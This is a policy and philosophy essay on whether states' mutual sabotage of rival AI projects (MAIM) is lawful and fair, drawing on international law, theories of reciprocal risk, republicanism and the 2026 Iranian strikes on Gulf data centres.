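The judges treated the fact that all the major navies ignored the protocol as a reason not to punish. They could have said that the protocol had therefore lapsed, but they left it in force. The case concerned one man's punishment rather than a dispute between states, so it can't support too much. But it suggests how a fair-minded outsider might treat two AI powers that had sabotaged each other. Both would have broken the law, but neither could fairly be very indignant at the other. Kant judged the army that mistreats a garrison in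 much the same way.

### Countermeasures and necessity

International law has two defences that require neither consent nor an armed attack. One is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop violating its rights. A countermeasure must be proportionate, involve no force, and target only the state that broke the law.

The law of countermeasures could justify some retaliation in kind. If China unlawfully corrupted an American AI model, the United States might be entitled to disrupt a Chinese project until China stopped and made amends. But a countermeasure requires an earlier wrong, and MAIM is meant to stop projects because of what they may lead to. No treaty forbids a state from building superintelligence or starting an intelligence recursion.

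The earlier wrong might instead be a breach of states' general duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad. Courts have applied this duty to pollution. A government that let its companies start a recursion without serious precautions might be in breach before anything went wrong. This seems the most promising legal route for MAIM's defenders, but it is untested and would cover only the danger of losing control of AI. A state that carefully developed AI to dominate its rivals would not breach this duty.

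Necessity looks like a better fit because it does not depend on any wrong by the other state. Under article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began to leak huge quantities of oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested.

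An intelligence recursion that was visibly getting out of control might be a comparable case, but most situations in which MAIM would operate are not. The defence is unavailable if the act would seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Bombing a wrecked tanker did its owners little harm, whereas both governments now say that AI is vital to them. The danger must also be imminent, which is hard to establish while experts still dispute it, and the state that relies on necessity has to prove its case. The conditions are so strict because, as the Commission recalls, Germany pleaded necessity when it invaded Belgium in 1914.

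Article 25 also bars a state from pleading necessity if it helped to bring the situation about. This counts directly against the argument from mutual vulnerability. The states whose exposure is supposed to make MAIM legitimate, such as the United States and China, are racing to build more powerful AI, partly because each fears the others' progress. The defence is therefore largely unavailable to them, though it might excuse a state with no AI programme, which could plausibly say that it had not contributed to the danger.

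### Will norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept most of this as a description of the present, since they predict only that norms will adapt. International law has adapted before. In 1945 President Truman claimed US rights to the oil and gas under the seabed off the country's coasts, well beyond its territorial waters. Other countries made similar claims, a treaty followed in 1958, and by 1969 the International Court of Justice regarded the basic right as customary law.

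That change happened because governments said openly what they were claiming. For the law to come to permit maiming attacks, a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project, admit it, and say that the law entitled it to do so because the project threatened dominance or loss of control. Other states would have to act on the same principle fairly consistently. Targeted states would have to respond as though the attacker had exercised a right. They could dispute that their own project was dangerous, but could not deny that states may attack dangerous projects. The practice would also have to be widespread and representative, and include the states most affected, which according to the 2018 commentary does not simply mean the most powerful ones.

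Custom needs no fixed period to form, but the commentary says there is no such thing as "instant custom". If superintelligence is only a few years away, the law may not have time to change before the attacks it is supposed to justify.

The standard is higher still for physical strikes. Under the Vienna Convention, only a new peremptory norm accepted by the international community of states as a whole can modify an existing one. Half a century of open nuclear deterrence had not produced that kind of agreement by 1996.

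No government is known to have done any of this by December 2026. Attacks on data centres have begun, but for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the attacks disrupted services including banking and payments. American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran that month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

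Iranian state television said that the strikes on Amazon's data centres were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. It did not say that Amazon was about to build something that would make the United States dominant. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that in wartime a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it brings a definite military advantage. If the armed forces were not using these centres and were not about to, the strikes were illegal. That test does not depend on how advanced an AI system is or what it might become, so even a lawful wartime strike would not be a precedent for attacking an AI laboratory in peacetime.

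Governments may well be running covert operations against AI projects too, but if so, they are not defending them as lawful. Kurosaki notes that China denied stealing millions of American personnel records in 2015, and that Russia denied breaking into American government networks through the software company SolarWinds. He draws on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but appeals to exceptions within it. A denial also leaves the rule intact, because the state claims no right to do what it is accused of.

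Governments have a reason to keep denying sabotage. A customary right to sabotage dangerous AI projects would belong to every state, including those that consider any American or Chinese success dangerous. The first government to claim the right publicly would give its rivals a legal argument for attacking its own laboratories, which it is spending heavily to protect.

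## Is the vulnerability equal, and would equality make it fair?

A state might have no fair complaint about sabotage even if it never agreed to it and keeps every legal right to object. If my barbecue smoke drifts into your garden and yours drifts into mine, neither of us owes the other anything, even though we never discussed it. A defender of MAIM can say the same about the leading states. Each imposes a risk of sabotage on its rivals and bears a similar risk from them, so perhaps none can call the arrangement unfair. This argument doesn't depend on tacit consent or precedent, but it holds only if reciprocity matters morally and the leading states are about equally exposed.

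### Pilots and householders

Accident law offers a well-developed account of why reciprocity might matter. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) argues that victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create the same danger of collision, so neither pilot owes the other anything unless one of them flew carelessly. People in the houses below pose no danger to aircraft, so if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner must compensate the residents even if the pilot was careful.

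Fletcher also discusses an English case in which a mill owner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although the fault lay with his contractors. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where everyone had a reservoir and each neighbour threatened the others with flooding.

Behind these cases is the principle that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People who take up a risky activity give up some of their own security in exchange for the freedom to pursue it. Fletcher calls this a waiver, but he infers it from what people do and does not ask whether they agreed to anything. MAIM's defenders could say that the leading AI states are like the pilots, since they have all chosen to fly. (States with no power to sabotage anyone look more like the householders.)

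Fletcher's pilots, however, collide by accident. He treats a deliberate blow as nonreciprocal because it suddenly raises the risk to one particular person. A maiming attack is also deliberate, and a pilot who accepts the risk of collision has not accepted the risk that another pilot will shoot him down.

A defender might answer that states which all prepare to sabotage each other form a community of their own. Fletcher allows that reckless drivers may impose reciprocal risks on one another, though not on careful drivers. But he does not extend this to deliberate attacks, and doing so would be a mistake, because it would imply that two feuding families owe each other nothing for the people they killed.

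Fletcher's principle also applies to the AI projects, where it counts against MAIM. If the United States and China both race towards superintelligence, each endangers the other in much the same way, so neither has much reason to complain about the other's project unless it is more reckless than its own. Even when a risk is excessive, Fletcher's remedy is to compensate whoever gets hurt, and he denies that the imbalance alone entitles anyone to stop the activity. Compensation would be worth little to a country that had been conquered, or to anyone after a loss of control. That is a good reason to prefer prevention, but it depends on the size of the danger, not on reciprocity.

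Adam Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, doubts that reciprocity matters much even for accidents. He looks for a moral reason behind Fletcher's principle and finds no compelling one. He thinks it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Whether or not two governments are equally exposed, these tests count heavily against one that starts an intelligence recursion to dominate its rivals, since it could have waited and would keep most of the gains. They count just as heavily against one that wrecks a harmless foreign project to catch up.

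### A fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, sets a stricter condition. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and asks what could override it. A larger benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that would let others exploit the person at risk. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, nobody could drive through a town of strangers.

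Hansson suggests that driving is acceptable because everyone exposed to its risks may also drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone who uses it lives near another factory that makes things you use. So he allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Hansson then finds that requiring everyone to benefit is still too weak. A society could protect its upper class and leave all the dangerous work to its lower class. If the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society, the system would work to everyone's advantage, but it would be plainly unfair. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that those at risk get a fair share of the advantages.

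This suits MAIM better than Fletcher's principle does in one respect, because the leading states need not be vulnerable in the same way. It is also harder to satisfy. In the invented figures used earlier for hypothetical consent, the leading state expected 0.8 from an unrestrained race and its rival expected 0.2, while a shared future was worth 0.6 to each. If the race also has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either, it is worth only 0.56 to the leader and 0.14 to its rival. A standoff that reliably led to the shared future would benefit both, but the leader would gain only 0.04 and the rival 0.46.

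Whether that is equitable depends on whether the leader was entitled to its 80% chance of dominating everyone else. If it was not, it can hardly complain of gaining little, because it had no right to what it gives up. Many Americans would disagree. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. But any government can hope that its own dominance would be benign, so a fair system of risk-taking could not give that hope much weight.

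Hansson also rejects the idea that imposing a risk requires the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, because people would all block each other, "creating a society of stalemates". MAIM gives each leading state a similar veto. MAIM's defenders want a stalemate over recursion. But without an agreed threshold, an anxious state might also use its veto against ordinary AI research, which would be as bad as letting any resident ban driving.

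### Power without law

A standoff might also be fair because it prevents domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with their choices arbitrarily, meaning at will and without being forced to respect their interests. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Nathan Wood applies this idea to states in *Republican International Relations* (2015).

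Pettit describes two ways to end domination, which he calls reciprocal power and constitutional provision. Reciprocal power means making the parties' resources more equal, so that the weaker can fend off the stronger. Constitutional provision means setting up an authority that protects both. MAIM has no such authority, so it could prevent domination only through reciprocal power.

But the weaker party in Pettit's account becomes able to defend itself, whereas states under MAIM leave their AI projects undefended and rely on being able to attack their rivals' projects. This makes them less secure than they would be if each could defend its own.

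The fear of punishment might still restrain them. Wood accepts that a power to interfere need not dominate anyone if a penalty reliably follows its misuse. But a state can only punish a rival if it knows which rival attacked. MAIM may work better as a deterrent because it doesn't require attribution, but a state that can sabotage others without being identified can also do so without being punished, which is what Pettit means by arbitrary power.

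Wood doubts that reciprocal power could ever free states from domination. He argues that weapons that protect a country can usually be used to attack another, that rich states could still bully poor ones by withholding trade, and that making states equally powerful would mean breaking up large countries against their people's will. He concludes that republicans must work towards a global state. His objections are weaker for the United States and China, which are much more evenly matched than the weak and strong neighbours he has in mind. But his point about trade still applies, because the United States controls much of China's supply of advanced chips.

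Pettit's theory might not protect both countries anyway. He thinks that only states which represent their people can claim freedom from domination by other states, and he might not count China among them. *The Domination of States* (2016) replies that dominating any state, representative or not, means dominating its people, because it takes away their basic power to shape their own institutions. This seems right, since Chinese citizens would gain no say over Chinese AI research if American officials decided what happened to it instead of Chinese ones. A defender of MAIM would need some reply of this kind to use Pettit's theory in support of a symmetrical standoff.

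### Who can reach whom?

China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power, according to recent estimates, and the United States has several times as much. In both countries, companies have put much of their computing power into a few very large sites, which makes each side easier to attack than its total computing power suggests.

If Mazarr and his RAND colleagues are right that either country would need nuclear weapons to hit the other's hundreds of targets, the two are equal mainly in being safe from physical attack, which does not help MAIM. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack altogether, so its vulnerability would disappear when MAIM most needed it.

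A quantitative model of physical strikes on computing power puts the number of targets at several dozen, so "hundreds" may be too many. The model starts from forecasts of how much computing power each country will have and how quickly better software will let developers do more with it. It then removes part of a country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches superhuman AI. The scenarios differ in the scale of the damage, whether it extends to the chip supply, whether the attacks continue, and whether the victim's government gives the surviving computers to its leading company.

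The result depends on the assumption that the victim keeps racing and pays for everything it had planned to build. It also depends on China's share of computing power falling from 14% to 9% before the attack, as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. A further assumption is that the attacker destroys only computing power, or the means of producing it, and leaves researchers and their ideas untouched.

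On these assumptions, physical strikes delay a country by one to five years, and strikes in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three. Destroying even 90% of a country's existing computing power makes little difference by itself, because companies add more each year than they did the year before. Pooling the surviving computing power in one company nearly offsets a fairly large attack. After a small attack, the leading company may even have more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

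These results depend on uncertain forecasts. The assumption that construction continues on schedule probably makes the estimated delays too short, because investors might well refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign government was likely to bomb. Still, the model provides little evidence that either country could hold the other back indefinitely by force.

It also suggests that the two countries are far from equally vulnerable. An American attack on several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely difficult, but the model's author thinks a Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible. China would have more sites to destroy, and its military is less able to operate overseas. Chinese developers also depend heavily on American-designed chips, so damage to America's supply chain would hurt them too. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would end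 up further behind than when it started.

China may be better placed on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Billy Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described a 2025 investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The investigators concluded that relatively cheap sabotage could disable leading American data centres for months. Many critical parts come mostly or entirely from China, which could delay repairs. OpenAI responded that the claims about its own security appeared outdated. The investigators were also arguing for much better protected facilities, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones. Their evidence still shows that having more computers does not make a country safer from every kind of attack.

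Fear of retaliation also affects the balance. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China has nuclear weapons too, so the United States would also hesitate. A state's power to sabotage its rival depends on the retaliation it expects as well as on its hackers and missiles.

The countries may also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Burying a data centre takes several times as long as building an ordinary one, and Gladstone's investigators warned that it may be impossible to upgrade some American sites to the security they need. But a country with far more computing power can more easily spread it out and keep some in reserve. If the United States followed Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make its AI industry more resilient, and China could not do the same,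 the two countries' vulnerability would become less equal.

### Equal in what?

Suppose state A has 75 units of computing power and state B has 15, and each attacks and destroys 80% of the other's computing power. A loses 60 units and keeps 15, while B loses 12 and keeps 3. Both lose the same percentage, but A loses five times as many units as B and still has five times as many left.

Other kinds of equality give very different results:

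| What is equal | A keeps | B keeps | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Percentage lost (80% each) | 15 | 3 | 5 to 1 |
| Amount lost (12 units each) | 63 | 3 | 21 to 1 |
| Amount left (3 units each) | 3 | 3 | none |

Equal percentage losses would not serve MAIM's purpose, though they may look the fairest. A reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney argued that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than on how advanced either is. An attack that takes the same percentage from both leaves that gap as wide as before. B might gain more from stealing A's best model than from destroying A's computers.

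Requiring the attacks to leave both states with equal computing power would close the gap, but that standard is too demanding. A would have to lose 96% of its computing power and B 80%, so the attacks would have to correct every inequality that existed before them. Few people think fairness requires states to have the same number of computers.

MAIM's purpose suggests a better measure, which is how easily each state can stop the other's bid for dominance. Suppose that a recursion takes at least 12 units of computing power. If each state lost 80% of its computing power, A could still run a recursion but B could not. To stop A, B would have to destroy more than 84% of A's computing power, while A could stop B by destroying just over 20% of B's. An actual recursion may have no sharp threshold, and better software would lower any threshold there was, but the example shows that two states can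 be equally vulnerable to damage without being equally able to block each other.

### Who is to be restrained?

The people who proposed MAIM usually describe it as binding everyone, but some of what they and other American writers recommend is less even-handed. In TIME, they called MAIM a framework designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and to "restrict the ambitions of rivals and malicious actors". They urged the United States to warn that a rival's destabilising project would provoke retaliation, expand its cyberattack capacity, watch its adversaries' AI programmes more closely, and tighten chip export controls. They also wanted the United States to depend less on Taiwan for chips, which would make it less exposed.

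However, the same article predicts that rivals would answer an American bid with their own. It was written for Americans, and an appeal to national advantage may have seemed the quickest way to persuade them. A government can also join a fair arrangement for selfish reasons. But a standoff that prevented anyone from gaining a decisive lead would also limit the United States, and a government that joined to preserve its advantage might leave once the standoff began to work.

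*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is more openly concerned with stopping one side. It recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on when and how it could block a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of its nine recommendations is about when China might be entitled to stop the United States.

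Holding an exercise does not commit a government to a policy, and officials who took part might learn that intervention was a terrible idea. CNAS also recommends talks with China about AI and rejects the view that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. But that position makes the proposed exercise harder to justify as part of a symmetrical standoff, because MAIM is meant to stop bids for dominance through superintelligence, and AGI is a much lower threshold. Stopping China from reaching AGI while allowing American companies to do so would be one-sided enforcement, even if China could in theory do the same to the United States.

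The United States already restrains China without sabotage by restricting which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Some of those companies get around the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, but in the strike model Washington narrows both routes. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths and other critical materials, but American companies could replace those more easily than Chinese companies could replace advanced chips.

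Refusing to sell something is different from destroying it. Countries are normally free to decide what they export, and the United States has no general duty to supply its main rival with computers. This defence of export controls would be weaker if the United States also tried to govern how data centres in third countries use chips they have already bought. Even if the controls are justified, they affect how fair the standoff is. If B has only 15 units partly because A has spent years limiting its supply, A cannot simply treat 75 and 15 as the natural starting point and promise that each side will risk the same percentage.

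### Is a power to block enough?

A defender can concede most of this and reply that the vulnerability need not be equal. Perhaps it is enough that each leading state can stop the others, however much each would lose. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council differ enormously in wealth and military strength, but each can veto a resolution, and a French veto is as effective as an American one. If China can stop an American recursion and the United States can stop a Chinese one, it may not matter that the Americans would lose more computers or rebuild them sooner.

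This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that the damage would be unequal. It identifies what the weaker state most needs from MAIM, which is protection against falling permanently under the other's control. It also simplifies the question of parity. The leading state can usually block its rival more easily than its rival can block it, so parity depends on whether the trailing state can block the leader.

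A state must also be able to block a rival's project without suffering more harm than it could bear. A French diplomat can veto a UN Security Council resolution by raising a hand. If China could stop an American project only by starting a war that would ruin it, the United States might reasonably expect it not to try, and the two governments would not have equal vetoes. The power to block must also last until the danger has passed. It would be of little use if the leading state could recover from an attack within months, or if its AI became good enough to defeat further sabotage.

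The power to block must also cover the same kinds of AI work on both sides. If the leading state attacks its rival's ordinary research whenever the rival starts to catch up, while continuing its own, it is using that power to stay ahead. The weaker state might still be able to prevent the worst outcome, but it would have a strong complaint about everything short of that.

On present evidence, China probably could not stop an American recursion for long by physical attack, at least not without consequences it would find intolerable. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks might be more effective, and according to the strike-model study, they could still deter if they were threatening enough. Nobody knows how well they would work, especially against a government that expected them. Rough parity in vulnerability is therefore possible, but the size and openness of today's data centres do not establish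 it.

The reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states could create parity on purpose. If they valued the stability of mutual vulnerability, they might agree to keep their computing power concentrated, let each other see where it was and what it was used for, and not harden it. Such an agreement could let a weaker state block a rival's projects when it otherwise couldn't. But the leading state would have to keep its own projects vulnerable to the rival whose access to chips it is now trying to cut off.

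## What of the people and states who have no say?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep their AI projects equally open to sabotage, and neither had any complaint against the other. Their agreement would not change what they owe to other people and states. Similarly, two drivers who agree to race on a public road may have no claim against each other if they crash, but they still have the same obligations to the people on the pavement.

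MAIM has many bystanders, including governments that can neither build superintelligence nor sabotage it, the citizens of the leading states, and the companies and customers whose services run in data centres that a rival might attack.

### States that can neither build nor sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. Most other governments are already at such a disadvantage and can do little about it. If a superintelligence escaped control, or a maiming attack led to a world war, people in Kenya or Chile could die because of decisions their governments had no part in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states unable to carry out sabotage may see few other ways to survive when an opponent nears a decisive advantage. A weak state might submit, but one with nuclear weapons and little hacking ability might threaten something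 much worse than a cyberattack.

If the standoff held, it could still do these states a lot of good. Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage could stall AI progress without any international cooperation. Such a stall would suit a country that fears superintelligence but has too little influence to get a treaty.

Such countries have few other means of restraining a foreign project. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still matter as markets or rule-makers. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that do evaluate models can act on what they find.

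World leaders at the United Nations called for limits on the superintelligence race in September 2026, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The African Union holds that any unauthorised access to another state's computer infrastructure is unlawful, which would rule out even some of the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. No middle power seems to have taken a public position on MAIM by name.

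Researchers have been more active than governments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help them cooperate. Middle powers could at least demand information. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, notes that companies often keep their most capable models unreleased, and wants Canada and the European Union to insist jointly on seeing more of them.

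Bello also objects to Washington's campaign to make "super intelligence" the ordinary name for AI. If the word covers every AI system, it can no longer mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. Governments outside the standoff would also find it harder to say which projects they wanted stopped.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much more ambitious plan, in which middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It contrasts this with a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning the race.

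This would give outsiders some power, but it could also make mistaken attacks more likely. In the earlier illustration, where each state had a one-in-ten chance of misjudging a harmless project, going from five possible attackers to ten would raise the chance of at least one mistake from 41% to 65%. A coalition could avoid this by deciding together, which MAIM does not require of the leading states.

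Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers could gain leverage by building the factories and chip plants that powerful AI will need. It also mentions the idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Placing them there would extend mutual vulnerability to some states that MAIM leaves out, but the poorest states still couldn't attack them.

For now, the largest powers mostly talk to each other. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman called the summit inconsequential and chilling because the three agreed on nothing significant. He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make smaller countries even more dependent.

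### Are citizens hostages?

Citizens of the leading states may be no better placed, even though their governments are supposed to act for them. Governments were supposed to do so under nuclear deterrence too, yet many philosophers thought deterrence treated citizens as hostages.

In *The Just War* (1968), the theologian Paul Ramsey made the point by imagining a holiday weekend when nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, however well it worked, because it would use the babies as a mere means of restraining the drivers. He objected to threats against cities for the same reason. But he did not reject all deterrence. He thought a government could aim only at military targets and still deter an enemy, who would fear the civilian deaths that such attacks would unavoidably cause.

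Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the hostages of deterrence are unlike the babies in Ramsey's analogy, because the threat neither injures nor confines them. People in Moscow and New York went to work and took holidays while missiles were aimed at them. Walzer still thought it was immoral to threaten to kill them. He believed that only a supreme emergency could excuse the threat, and that nuclear weapons had made this emergency permanent.

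In *Morality, Prudence, and Nuclear Weapons* (1993), Steven Lee also treats deterrence as a form of hostage-holding. A hostage-holder threatens innocent people to control somebody else. This puts the hostages at risk without their consent, and Lee thinks that is a serious objection even if the threat works and nobody gets hurt.

Much of this objection does not apply when the target is a machine. A nuclear threat against a city is a threat to kill the people who live there, so destroying the city when it was empty would not carry out the threat. But a state that disabled an AI project without hurting anyone would have got everything it wanted. Disabling the project is more like clamping a dangerous driver's car than tying a baby to it. If the attack also killed a technician or shut down a hospital's computers, that might well be wrong, but the attacker would not have been using the victims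 to control their government.

MAIM therefore has a moral advantage over MAD on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but the advantage is less clear higher up. In Delaney's account of how MAIM might work, the United States backs down after an attack because it fears a third world war, which is largely a fear for American lives. A standoff over computers may therefore still depend on threats to cities. A defender can say that those threats exist with or without MAIM, so it puts no new people under threat, but it does add another kind of crisis in which leaders might carry the threats out.

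An attacker might also choose a data centre *because* civilians depend on it, hoping they would press their government to give in. This would again make civilians hostages, with their bank accounts and medical records at stake instead of their lives. Walzer's reassurance that the hostages live undisturbed applies less to MAIM than to MAD, since *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use cyberattacks as well as threaten them.

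Mutual assured AI malfunction might protect citizens from their own government as well as from foreigners. A government with sole control of superintelligence might need its people much less as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and so have less reason to listen to them. An American who feared what some future president would do with that power might be glad that China could stop a US project to build superintelligence.

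### Who authorised this?

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because they let one person kill millions of people without asking anyone. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Scarry thinks the need for soldiers was a second safeguard, because a government had to persuade much of the population to fight, and people could refuse. A nuclear launch avoids both safeguards because it requires no vote in Congress and very few soldiers.

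Her argument about authorisation also applies to disabling a computer, though her argument about the scale of the killing does not. A small team can carry out a cyberattack, and a legislature cannot debate an operation it has not heard of. American law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress of a sensitive military cyber operation, but allows it to do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

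Citizens have no more say over being attacked than over attacking. The Senate voted on the ABM Treaty before Americans promised to stay exposed to Soviet missiles. If MAIM is only a tacit understanding, there is nothing to vote on. (Chinese citizens could not have voted a treaty down either.)

A legislature could debate a general policy of sabotaging dangerous projects, and of leaving its own country's projects exposed, without revealing any particular operation. A defender might answer that voters delegate secret operations to the governments they elect, which is reasonable for individual acts of espionage but less so for the general policy. Lack of time is also a worse excuse than it was for nuclear weapons, because a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, whereas a government can discuss years ahead what it would do about a rival's intelligence recursion.

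A leading state could therefore answer much of Scarry's objection by passing a law. Even then, only its own citizens would have authorised the policy, not the people in other countries who might suffer from it.

### The Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 give some idea of what people who have no say might suffer, although they were wartime attacks, not attempts to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may also have wanted to hurt the Gulf's reputation among investors, send a message to supporters of the American military, and disrupt daily life.

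Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. In Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), Amazon describes structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. The buildings had guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to stop intruders and are no help against drones.

*The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that two large banks in the Emirates, Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, had intermittent failures in their mobile and phone banking. The payment firms Alaan and Hubpay also reported disruption, as did Careem, the region's leading taxi and delivery platform, which took 48 hours to restore its services fully.

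The Peninsula's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports further trouble in Bahrain later in the month. People could not reach the government's online procedures portal, and the main telecommunications company apologised to customers for a technical problem. A year earlier, Amazon had boasted that it and other cloud services hosted more than 85% of the Bahraini government's computing work.

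The damage also affected people in Pakistan. SadaPay, a Pakistani payments app, ran on Amazon's servers in Bahrain, and Dawn reported that the app had stopped working for all its users. Probably few of them knew that their access to their money depended on servers in Bahrain.

The lasting losses fell on customers who had kept no copies of their data elsewhere. The harm looked fairly small at first. Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that more damage in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September the company said that it could not restore data held only there or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, though most customers had already moved.

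UNIDIR warns that when armed forces and civilians use the same data centres, attacks on them become more likely and the failures spread through civilian life. It also warns that a neutral state hosting computers that another state's military relies on could be bombed in a war it had not joined. MAIM could create the same danger, since American technology companies run facilities in many other countries.

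In March, soon after the first strikes, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace published *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a legal assessment in which Buzatu concludes that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must treat it as civilian if they remain in doubt. Even if the armed forces use a data centre, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. These rules are hard to apply to cloud computing, because companies move work between buildings and outsiders cannot see what is running where.

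Lawyers also disagree about what counts as civilian harm. Just Security explains that the United States and Israel regard an indivisible building with some military use as entirely a military target, so an attacker need not count the damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage. On the American view, a bank's computers might have no separate protection if a military system ran in the same building.

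SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. It points out that hospitals could make fatal mistakes if they lost access to patient records. But it also recommends, as Buzatu does, that governments and companies keep military and civilian work apart.

How far the Gulf example applies to MAIM depends on what an attacker hits. A site used only to train AI models might host no banks or taxi apps, and disabling it might barely affect the public. A data centre that both trained models and hosted such services would be more like the ones in the Gulf. The distinction might not last, because a government that lost its main training site could take over commercial data centres to continue the project, and its rival would then have a reason to attack those too. According to RUSI, most states lack a detailed picture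 of which of their critical services depend on which data centres. A foreign attacker would probably know even less about who would lose services.

Some of the companies and people affected have more influence than others. Amazon has lobbyists in Washington and data centres on several continents, while a SadaPay customer has neither. An AI company might even welcome MAIM if it was racing only because its rivals were. Its users would share in any protection from a disastrous superintelligence, but they would have to hope that the protection was worth more to them than the services they lost.

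### Benefits that nobody asked for

A defender of MAIM could say that outsiders benefit greatly from it, because it stops one state from dominating everyone and makes a loss of control over AI less likely. If outsiders get these benefits while the leading states do the dangerous work, perhaps they should accept an occasional outage.

A successful standoff would benefit outsiders, but success is uncertain. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a successful standoff would reduce this to 10%. Delaney estimated about a one-in-four chance that MAIM would delay American AI by six months or more. If we generously count that delay as success, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%, or 25%. MAIM would therefore lower the risk to outsiders by five percentage points, and if it added more than five points to the risk of a catastrophic war, it would leave them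 worse off.

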